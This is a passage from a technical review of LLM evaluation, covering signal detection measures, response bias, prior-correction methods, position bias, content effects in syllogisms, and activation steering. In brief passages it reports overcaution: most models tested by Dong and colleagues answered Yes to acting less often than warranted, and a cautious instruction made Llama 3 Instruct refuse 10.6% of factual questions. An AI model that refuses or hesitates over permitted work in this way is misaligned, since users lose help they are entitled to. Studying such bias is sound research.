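*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from bias. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, which control how randomly a model samples its words, giving 168,000 answers. The evidence was the average log-probability per token of each answer, and the two classes were correct and incorrect answers, so sensitivity here means how well a model's own probabilities separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

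At a temperature of 1, Mistral 7B Instruct had a higher ECE than Llama 3 8B Instruct (.112 against .089) but also a higher d_a (1.97 against 1.39). Cacioli concludes that Mistral separates right from wrong answers better despite its worse calibration. However, Llama had the higher AUC (.773 against .713), which suggests the opposite, and Cacioli warns that Mistral's d_a depends heavily on how one groups the probabilities. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ECE mixes sensitivity with bias, although this does follow from ECE's definition.

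The two measures disagree because the evidence doesn't follow normal distributions. If it did, a plot of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) would be a straight line, with a slope equal to the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by that for right answers. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. Mistral's slope of .57 would mean that the evidence for its right answers varied about 1.75 times as much as the evidence for its wrong ones. For people judging syllogisms, the ratio was about 1.1. Cacioli suggests that a model knows some correct answers very well and others barely at all.

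But when Cacioli fitted the bell curves directly, the base version of Llama had a ratio of 1.17 instead of the 0.78 given by its slope, which would mean that its right answers varied less than its wrong ones. The simple d' is therefore unsafe for this kind of evidence, and AUC is safer because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions.

Log-probability also mixes correctness with fluency. Cacioli scored reference answers against wrong answers that the models had written themselves, and found almost no separation in most conditions. Against randomly chosen wrong answers, the separation (d_a) was between 1.7 and 3.4. A model's own errors use wording the model is likely to produce, so they score well despite being wrong.

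### Temperature is not a threshold

Before sampling a word, the model divides its logits by the temperature T. If the only possible answers are YES and NO and the margin is m, then:

probability of YES = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

With a margin of 2 nats, the probability of YES is .98 at a temperature of 0.5, .88 at 1 and .73 at 2. YES remains the more likely answer at any temperature. A threshold shift can change which answer is more likely, because it subtracts a constant from the margin. Subtracting 3 nats leaves a margin of −1, and the probability of YES at a temperature of 1 drops to .27.

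Sampling at temperature T is mathematically the same as adding random noise, scaled by T, to the margin and answering YES if the total is above zero. A higher temperature therefore makes the sampled answers less sensitive to the evidence. It also pulls the hit rate and the false-alarm rate towards one half, which can look like a weaker bias.

For longer answers, temperature also changes which answer the model writes. Changing it affected both the threshold and sensitivity, although Cacioli had predicted that only the threshold would move, much as it does when the rewards for hits and false alarms change in experiments with people. For the base version of Llama on trivia questions, AUC rose from .751 to .857 between the lowest and highest temperatures, while accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The rise in AUC, which reflects no gain in knowledge, probably occurred because random sampling produced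 more improbable answers, most of them wrong and easy to tell apart from the right ones.

The threshold is hard to interpret in this experiment because the models never had to accept or reject an answer. Instructions to be bold or cautious didn't shift the threshold cleanly either. The cautious instruction led Llama 3 Instruct to refuse 10.6% of the questions and lowered the sensitivity of both instruction-trained models.

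### Asking the question in reverse

Questionnaires have long used reverse-keyed items to separate a preference for certain answers from what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose a neuroticism questionnaire asks people to rate statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things", which is forward-keyed, and disagree with "I keep my cool", which is reverse-keyed. A person who agrees with both is probably favouring one end of the scale regardless of what the statements say.

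Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as two equations, where θ is the trait, b is the response bias and m is the midpoint of the scale:

average forward rating = θ + b

average reverse rating = 2m − θ + b

Solving them gives:

θ = m + (forward − reverse) / 2

b = (forward + reverse) / 2 − m

On a five-point scale, someone who averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items has a trait score of 4 and no bias, while someone who averages 4 on both has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. Forward items alone would not distinguish the two.

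Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Respondents' average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation ρ was −.82 among people and +.68 among models. The share of variance due to bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five personality traits, this share was 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models.

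These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's answers comes from bias. The models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint, so traits could explain little of the variation between models. Some models gave high ratings to everything and others gave low ones, so the bias was not a general tendency to agree. Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, and among open models bias fell only weakly with size.

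Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable when it isn't. Psychologists usually check whether answers to different items agree, and a bias makes them agree if every item is forward-keyed. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, the models' apparent consistency fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −.95), and it was close to zero when half the items were reversed. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes a similar problem. Long and short versions of the same questionnaire gave similar profiles (correlations of .74 and .77), but those profiles correlated at only .11 to .31 with profiles based on the models' responses to realistic scenarios.

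Dong and colleagues applied the same idea to decisions about whether to act. They described an object in some state, such as a very dry room, and asked whether using a particular tool, such as a humidifier, would be a wise choice. A fixed rule scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brought the object to its normal state. They then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

probability of Yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

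The slope a measures sensitivity, and the threshold τ is the score at which the model is equally likely to answer Yes or No. Of the 21 models with well-estimated thresholds, 18 answered Yes less often than they should have. For nine of the 21, the share of Yes answers never reached one half at any score, so τ is an extrapolation and is more useful for ranking models than as an exact value.

The researchers also asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where No means that the model favours acting. A preference for the word No makes a model look reluctant to act in the original wording and eager in the reversed one, while a reluctance to act makes it look reluctant in both. In four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent caution came from a preference for No. The other 12 remained reluctant to act even after the researchers corrected for that preference.

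### Dividing out the prior

Once evaluators have an estimate of the prior, they can correct each answer's probability by dividing:

corrected score = P(answer | question) / P_prior(answer)

Dividing by the prior is a subtraction in logarithms, so it undoes the addition of prior and evidence in the counting example. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) illustrates the correction with a model whose prior over four options is .4 for A and .2 for each of the others. On a new question, the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of .5, .3, .1 and .1. Dividing these by the prior gives 1.25, 1.5, .5 and .5, so the answer changes from A to B.

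Evaluators estimate the prior in three main ways, all of which date from 2021 to 2023.

People typically used OpenAI's GPT-3 by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that its answers leaned towards labels that were common among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. Reordering four example film reviews could change the accuracy of a small version from 54% to 93%. To measure this bias, the researchers kept the examples but replaced the review to be classified with "N/A". In one case, GPT-3 gave this blank input a 61.8% chance of being positive. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the blank input. With two labels, a review in this case is then classified as positive only if GPT-3 gives it more than a 61.8% chance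 of being positive, instead of more than 50%. When the largest GPT-3 classified news articles without any examples, the correction raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%.

The method assumes that a blank input carries no evidence, which isn't always true. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that if the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and both are "N/A", the match may suggest that one follows from the other. The choice of blank also affects accuracy, which in one test on news articles was 48.5% without correction, 57.3% with "abc" as the blank and 64.5% with "N/A".

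**Neutral contexts.** Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, addressed questions whose options are phrases instead of fixed labels. One asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can win because it is a more common word. Holtzman and colleagues therefore divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much the question raises the probability of the answer:

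PMI = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral phrase)

For the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on one set of science questions, OpenBookQA, from 33.2% to 58.0%.

Competition from synonyms may not fully explain the gain from dividing by the prior. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) explains that this competition can't change the winner when the unlisted answers' total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "bathtub" and other unlisted answers total .2 and the top two options differ by .3, moving that .2 to the runner-up wouldn't change the winner. If dividing by the prior does change the winner in such a case, it must be correcting something else, such as a preference for common phrases.

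**Rotated options.** Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied preferences for the letters A to D. An early Llama model with 30 billion parameters chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8% of the time, although each was correct equally often. Its accuracy was 68.2% when the researchers put every correct answer at A and 41.2% when they put every one at D. Their method, PriDe, works as follows:

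1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Ask each one several times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter.
3. For each letter, average the log-probabilities over the rotations. Convert the averages into probabilities with the softmax function to get the prior for that question.
4. Average these priors over the sample.
5. Ask each remaining question once and divide the probability of each letter by its average prior.

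A two-option example shows why this works. Suppose a model prefers the letter A by 2 nats and the correct option by 1 nat. The margin for A is 2 + 1 = 3 when the correct option is at A and 2 − 1 = 1 when it is at B, so the model answers A both times. Averaging the two margins cancels the content preference and leaves 2, the preference for the letter. Subtracting 2 from each margin gives 1 and −1, so the model now chooses the correct option in both orders. The method needs no answer key, but it assumes that the letter and the content contribute independently and that reordering the options doesn't change how the model judges them.

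| Method | Source of the estimated prior | Preference it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | The model's answer to a blank input | A label that the prompt favours | The blank input may itself suggest an answer |
| PMI | Each option's probability after a neutral phrase | Common words and phrases | Common phrases may be correct |
| PriDe | The average over rotated options | Letters and their positions | The model may favour an option's content |

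### Do recent models still need correction?

Recent models still favour some answer positions, though less when they reason before answering. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed every correct answer at A, then at B, C and D in turn, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. When the models answered immediately, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking them to think step by step reduced the gap to 5.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for DeepSeek but did not change it for GPT-5.2. Models trained to reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias. Zheng and colleagues had found that step-by-step prompts did little for GPT-3.5, so older results may not hold for newer models.

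Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the trend is uneven. Without reasoning, the largest Qwen3 model had a gap of 12.1 points, while the 8-billion-parameter version had a gap of 6.6. The bias also depends on the language of the question, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning.

A correction for letter preference may also miss the main bias if a model favours certain positions instead. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, removing the letters nearly eliminated GPT-3.5's bias, while shuffling them barely changed it, which suggests that the bias came mainly from the letters. Position seems to matter more with 160 options, because *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models still concentrated their answers on the options listed first when the numbering ran backwards.

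Rotating the options can't remove a preference for their content. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested models on questions where a popular option was wrong. Step-by-step prompts and warnings improved accuracy by no more than 4 points, while a correction based on each option's popularity improved it by 21 to 34. Penalising popularity is bound to help on such questions, but it could lower accuracy where the popular answer is usually right.

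Researchers still use PMI to score base models. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to three multiple-choice benchmarks and uses other scoring rules for the rest. The choice of rule can change the results considerably. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules picked the same option only 58.0% of the time in one case and 63.4% in another. An evaluator who tries several rules and reports only the highest score may therefore overstate what a model can do. That study avoided this by choosing PMI in advance.

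### What correction cannot do

Removing the prior is a mistake when the prior is informative. Suppose 90% of a shop's reviews are positive and a model has learned this. Its prior favours "positive" by about 2.2 nats. If a review contains 1 nat of evidence for "negative", the total still favours "positive" by 1.2 nats, a probability of 77%. Removing the prior would change the answer to "negative", which would usually be wrong. Holtzman and colleagues found that PMI lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easy set of school science questions. Many of the correct answers were stock phrases, so a preference for likely phrases had been helping.

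Errors in the estimated prior can also carry over into the corrected scores. *PromptNCE* (2026) shows that this risk depends on the task. On a dataset of words, ranking answers by their base rates alone had a correlation of .86 with the true PMI ranking, so even a modest error in the base rates would matter. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −.03.

A better threshold does not guarantee trustworthy confidence. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, note that corrections for label priors aim to improve accuracy, not calibration. Their method uses the model's record on the solved examples in the prompt to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. It then rescales all the logits by the same positive factor, which changes the model's confidence but never its answer.

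With fixed labels such as YES and NO, subtracting one constant from every margin can't improve sensitivity, because the questions keep the same ranking. If the two classes are equally common and their margins follow bell curves of equal spread, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d'/2), so a model with a d' of 1 can reach at most 69%. PMI instead removes a separate prior for each phrase. These priors can distort the ranking of the scores, so removing them may reveal evidence the model had already computed, but it can't add any.

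Dong and colleagues compared changes in threshold with changes in sensitivity. They made copies of four models, altered the copies' hidden states to favour acting, and trained the original models to imitate them. This moved the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity, and accuracy rose by one to five points. Training the same models on the correct answers increased sensitivity and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

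The direction of a threshold shift also matters. When the researchers altered the hidden states of five models to favour acting, and tested them on five other benchmarks, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark pairs. When they chose the direction and size of the shift using fifty labelled examples from each benchmark, it fell in only one.

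## Do language models reason worse about implausible conclusions, or only answer differently?

Language models accept plausible conclusions too readily, much as people do. Researchers call this a content effect and usually measure it as a difference in accuracy, which can't distinguish weaker reasoning from a shifted threshold for accepting conclusions. Two studies give enough detail to calculate d', a measure of how well a model tells valid arguments from invalid ones, separately for plausible and implausible conclusions. In one of them, most models had a stricter threshold for implausible conclusions and also seemed worse at telling whether the arguments for them were valid.

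### From the first tests to reasoning models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) adapted the Evans design for language models. They wrote twelve sets of four syllogisms. The four syllogisms in a set used the same three terms, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, and covered every combination of valid or invalid argument and believable or unbelievable conclusion. The researchers tested human participants and five models, including GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

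All five models and the people were more accurate when logic and belief pointed to the same answer, mainly because they tended to call an argument valid whenever they found its conclusion believable. The models' results use scores corrected with PMI. Without the correction, several models called every argument valid, and this preference for one label would have hidden any effect of content.

High accuracy can also hide a content effect. In an easier task, the models had to complete sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are...". They were almost always right, and content had no reliable effect on their accuracy. But they were less confident when the right answer contradicted common knowledge, as measured by the gap between the corrected scores of the top two answers.

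*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when a syllogism's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted. The gap was only 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, both of which reason before answering, but it was 28 points for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, which also does so.

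The Qwen figure probably has little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which left only 38 believable ones. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agree were invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they conflict were valid. A model that tends to answer "incorrect" will therefore score much higher on the first group, even if it ignores content. Qwen accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones, and those rates would be enough to produce a gap of about 30 points between the groups.

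The same imbalance can hide a real effect. Believable conclusions probably made Gemma 3 27B more likely to accept an argument, although its gap of −13.7 points suggests the opposite. Its strong tendency to answer "correct" would by itself produce a gap of about −25 points.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a better-balanced set of 1,280 syllogisms, half with plausible conclusions and half with implausible ones. They measured how much more accurate a model was on valid arguments when the conclusion was plausible, and on invalid arguments when it was implausible, then averaged the two differences. An average of 0 means no content effect, and 1 means that plausibility alone decides the answer.

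When the ten models answered immediately, their content effects ranged from .063 to .418. With step-by-step reasoning, they ranged from −.006 to .147. The effect shrank in every model except Qwen3-32B, where it was already small and barely changed (.063 to .064). Even after reasoning, Qwen3-32B rejected 13% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions and only 1% of those with plausible ones.

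Reasoning therefore removes most of the effect but not always all of it. Syllogisms may also be too easy to reveal the effect that remains in the strongest models. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) found content effects outside syllogisms too, in inferences about what is obligatory and what is certain.

### How SemEval-2026 scored content effects

SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, included a task on content effects in 2026. Teams built systems that judged whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of plausibility. The ranking used this score, with accuracy and content effect both in percentage points:

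score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect in this formula is the average of two gaps. The plausibility gap compares accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity. The validity gap compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. Both use absolute differences, so opposite errors can't cancel. The SemEval task's organisers describe the validity gap as a measure of bias towards a particular validity label, so half of the "content effect" doesn't measure the effect of content.

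In the earlier example with equal d', a more lenient threshold for believable conclusions lowered the group's accuracy from .75 to about .71, so a difference in accuracy does not prove a difference in reasoning.

The formula turns this small loss of accuracy into a large loss of score. If the group had kept its stricter threshold throughout, its accuracy would have been 75% in all four conditions, and it would have had a content effect of zero and a score of 75. With the shifted threshold, it correctly judges 91% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 50% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy is then about 73%, both gaps are 20.5 points, and its score is 18.

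The score penalises a fixed threshold as heavily as one that moves with plausibility. A competition may reasonably penalise the moving threshold, since an ideal reasoner's would stay fixed. But a system that accepts 91% of valid and 50% of invalid arguments, regardless of their content, has a plausibility gap of zero and a validity gap of 41, so its content effect is again 20.5.

One competing team's system came close to this case. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, used a language model to translate each syllogism into formal logic and a theorem prover to check it. Translation errors usually made valid arguments come out invalid, so the system called too many arguments invalid. It was right on 50.5% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0% and 97.2%. Believability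 made little difference to accuracy, yet the system's content effect was 26.28.

Small test sets make the score unreliable as well. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated the content effect to expect from a system that is equally accurate in all four conditions:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

Here a is accuracy as a proportion and N is the number of arguments in each condition. The result is above zero because a random difference in accuracy counts as positive whichever condition it favours. The English test set had about 48 arguments per condition, so an unbiased system with 98% accuracy should show a content effect of about 2.3. That effect alone cuts its score to less than half that of a perfect system. Only four submissions to this part of the competition had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased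 system would produce.

The formula also casts doubt on an improvement reported by Akinfaderin and Diallo. Their main system took a vote among five combinations of model and prompt, and used the theorem prover to settle votes of three to two. With the prover, the content effect fell from 3.39 to 2.85, which they describe as a 16% reduction. But for unbiased systems with the same accuracy and test size, the formula predicts content effects of about 4.0 without the prover and 3.8 with it. Chance alone could produce both measured values, so they are not evidence that the prover reduced bias.

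### Calculating d' from published results

Calculating d' for each condition requires separate acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments with each kind of conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues show these rates only in a graph. Poddar and colleagues combine the conditions, and argue that signal detection is unnecessary because their models gave yes-or-no answers instead of confidence ratings. But a yes-or-no answer also depends on a threshold, and a single accuracy figure can't show where that threshold is.

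Akinfaderin and Diallo report accuracy in all four conditions. Their prover-only system has a d' of 2.07 for believable conclusions and 2.01 for unbelievable ones. For the vote among language models, before the prover intervenes, the corresponding values are 3.03 and 3.15. Neither result suggests that implausible conclusions impair reasoning.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also report all four accuracies, and their results look different. The table gives d' and the threshold c (higher is stricter) for six models that answered without step-by-step reasoning.

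| Model | d', plausible | d', implausible | c, plausible | c, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.52 | 1.87 | −0.15 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.26 | 1.51 | −0.37 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.06 | 2.18 | −0.69 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.26 | 2.17 | −0.30 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.82 | 2.68 | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.12 | 2.23 | −0.66 | 0.45 |

All six models apply a stricter threshold to implausible conclusions. This is nearly the whole effect for Qwen3-32B, but the other five also have clearly lower sensitivity (d') when the conclusion is implausible. Four more models in the study accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, which makes d' infinite without a small, standard adjustment to the rates. With that adjustment, their sensitivity is also lower for implausible conclusions.

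Evans and colleagues found the opposite pattern in people, whose judgments seemed more logical when they disbelieved the conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues found that human-like pattern in three of their five models. The reversal in the newer results doesn't depend on using d', because the old interaction index is also negative or close to zero for all ten models.

The evidence for lower sensitivity is provisional. Each condition contained only 75 to 120 test arguments, and the standard error of the difference between a model's two d' values is about 0.4. A threshold shift alone could also explain the results for Qwen3-14B, but only if evidence varied about three times as much among the invalid arguments as among the valid ones. Researchers could check this by calculating the AUC of the models' logit margins separately for plausible and implausible conclusions.

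False premises may also contribute to the difficulty. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, such as "All canines are cats", while one with a true conclusion can have two true premises. A model that struggles to reason from false premises would therefore have lower sensitivity for implausible conclusions even if the conclusions themselves had no effect.

### The directions for validity and plausibility

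Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' hidden states. They gave each model two tasks: judging whether syllogisms were valid, and judging whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true. They then calculated a direction for validity as follows:

1. Record the hidden state at a given layer just before the model writes its answer.
2. Average the hidden states for all the arguments that the model calls valid.
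3. Do the same for all the arguments that it calls invalid.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

The plausibility direction is the average for statements the model calls true minus the average for those it calls false. Both calculations use the model's own answers rather than the correct ones, so the directions describe what accompanies its judgments, including mistaken ones.

The researchers tested each direction by steering, which means changing a model's hidden states while it runs. They added the validity direction when a model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". Steering in late layers reversed nearly every answer, but steering in early layers changed almost nothing. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgments of truth.

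The researchers compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. In the layers where steering worked, the average similarity was between .48 and .64 for the two models they examined most closely. For comparison, they also extracted directions for judging whether a request was harmful and for judging which of two categories was broader. The similarity of these directions to the validity direction was between −.17 and .13.

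In some late layers of every model except Qwen3-4B, steering with the plausibility direction also reversed most judgments of validity, and steering with the validity direction reversed most judgments of truth. In Qwen3-4B, steering this way reversed at most about half the answers. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, when the similarity between the two directions was .1 higher, the content effect was about .056 higher on average.

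### Response bias or contaminated evidence?

The overlap could mean that plausibility distorts the model's evidence about validity, or that "valid" and "true" share a late step in which the model prepares an approving answer. The comparison tasks don't rule out the second explanation, because neither "harmless" nor a label for the broader category expresses approval of a claim. A better test would reverse the labels, for example by asking whether an argument is flawed, so that the correct answer for a valid argument is "no".

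Step-by-step reasoning also complicates the contamination account. It greatly reduced content effects, but the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions did not change significantly. A model can therefore judge validity almost independently of plausibility even when the two directions are closely aligned. Perhaps the reasoning produces such strong evidence about validity that plausibility no longer changes the answer.

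Real contamination can look exactly like response bias. Suppose a plausible conclusion moves the hidden state by 1.5 units along the plausibility direction, and the cosine similarity between the plausibility and validity directions is 0.6. The state then moves by 0.9 units along the validity direction, whether the argument is valid or not. The evidence distributions for valid and invalid arguments shift by the same amount, which creates the ambiguity that Singmann and Kellen described in people.

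Overlapping directions can therefore explain why models accept plausible conclusions more often, but not, by themselves, why sensitivity falls for implausible ones. Sensitivity would fall only if an implausible conclusion disrupted the computation of validity or made its result noisier. According to Akinfaderin and Diallo, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for interference at an earlier stage, when models link the two premises of a syllogism, and found that other attention components bring beliefs about the world into the process.

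### Steering against the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to remove the content effect by steering the model away from judgments of plausibility. They subtracted the average hidden state in the truth task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result while the model judged syllogisms. For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from .348 to .072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so steering must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. They report a much larger gain for Qwen3-14B, from 86.5% to 96.7%, but one of their tables lists the same 96.7% for that model with step-by-step reasoning and no steering, so the figure may be a copying error.

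In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) computed a steering direction from 2,400 training syllogisms. They averaged the hidden states that led to correct answers and subtracted the average of those that led to wrong answers. They added α times this direction at a layer about three quarters of the way through the network, testing values of α from −3 to 3.

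The table gives each model's results with its best α, a choice that favours the method. Valentino and colleagues use the same broad definition of content effect as SemEval, so some of the improvement may come from removing a preference for one label.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
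| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |

Steering with a fixed α did not improve Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B. Negative values of α generally made models more accurate on valid arguments and positive values made them more accurate on invalid ones, which is the same effect that a change in threshold has.

K-CAST therefore makes α depend on the argument. It compares the current hidden state with stored states from training arguments, finds the most similar ones and checks whether most of those arguments were valid. It then steers the model towards the matching answer. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and cut its content effect from 17.5 to 4.0, but it did not change Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy.

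K-CAST in effect uses a probe to override the model's answers. The gain for Llama shows that its hidden states contained information about validity that its answers didn't fully reflect, but it doesn't show that steering improved the model's reasoning. The probe may also have learned to recognise particular argument forms, because the syllogisms all came from a fixed list.

Steering had modest side effects on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B but larger ones on Gemma 2 9B. Perplexity on English text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, rose by 2% for Llama, 4% for Qwen and 9% for Gemma. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma. On Rulebreakers, which tests whether models notice when formal logic leads to a conclusion that people would reject on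 factual grounds, Gemma's score fell from 92.0% to 85.6%, Llama's fell by 1.6 points and Qwen's stayed the same.

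## How does a familiar answer displace the one a model has worked out?

When a model misjudges a syllogism, its verdict doesn't show whether it had first reached the right one. Replies to some simpler tasks do show this. For example, Llama 3 spelled out "infidel" and then wrote "infield", so its reply contained both the answer it had worked out and the more familiar one that replaced it. Researchers have looked for the same displacement in counting, acronyms and pictures, where they usually have to infer what the model had worked out.

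### From the right letters to the wrong word

The idea that a model's prior can favour a likely answer over the correct one comes from *Embers of Autoregression*. Poor results on unlikely answers fit this account, but they could also mean that the model finds unusual text hard. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted which wrong answers would appear. They replaced one word in ordinary sentences with an unlikely word of similar spelling, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and encoded the sentences by shifting each letter 13 places. When decoding them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote the expected word (here "own") more often than the correct one.

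The prior doesn't explain every substitution. With a rarer cipher, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a less common word. The instructions had mentioned ciphers and decoding, and that vocabulary carried over into the answer.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) examined the step at which a familiar word replaces the decoded one in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. GPT-4 had to decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time and then write out the whole word. Some correct answers were common words such as "mariner", and others were nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The table gives counts out of 100 strings.

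| Shift and type of answer | Letters all correct | Final answer correct | Right letters, wrong answer | Wrong letters, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 places, common words | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| 4 places, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| 13 places, common words | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
| 13 places, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |

GPT-4 decoded the letters of common words and nonsense about equally well. Nearly all the difference in accuracy arose when it assembled the letters into a word. With common words, its output prior corrected many more answers than it made wrong.

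A preference for familiar words may not explain all the wrong answers that followed correct letters, because some may have been copying slips. It also can't explain how GPT-4 got 19 nonsense-word answers right after decoding their letters wrongly. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model had partly memorised the 13-place cipher, which is common on internet forums, and so had another way to reach the answer.

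GPT-4 also needed to write the letters down. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as when it answered with no steps. So in this task the worked-out answer was in the text GPT-4 wrote, and there is little sign that it could have reached that answer without writing the letters.

Memorisation is the main rival explanation for the advantage of common words. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found that GPT-4o decoded all of their ordinary English texts at a shift of 3 but only 28% of random strings. They suspect that it had memorised pairs of words and their coded forms. Encoding is a rough check, because the correct output is gibberish for both kinds of text, so an output prior should matter little. At a shift of 3, GPT-4o still encoded 64% of the ordinary texts and only 4% of the random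 ones, which suggests memorisation. At a shift of 6, it couldn't encode either kind, yet it decoded 80% of the ordinary texts and 40% of the random strings. A preference for real words more likely explains that gap.

Training a model to reason at length reduces these errors, but its accuracy still depends on how likely the correct answer is. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, in all four tasks that varied the answer's likelihood, including reversing lists of words and decoding Pig Latin.

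### Had Llama 3 already computed the answer?

Zhang and colleagues asked whether Llama 3 8B holds the information needed for the right answer even when it gives a more common one. They gave the model three tasks: counting a row of identical letters, decoding words whose letters had been shifted by one place, and joining the first letters of words such as "clotted outcast maestro parrots outlast subzero ennoble", which gives COMPOSE.

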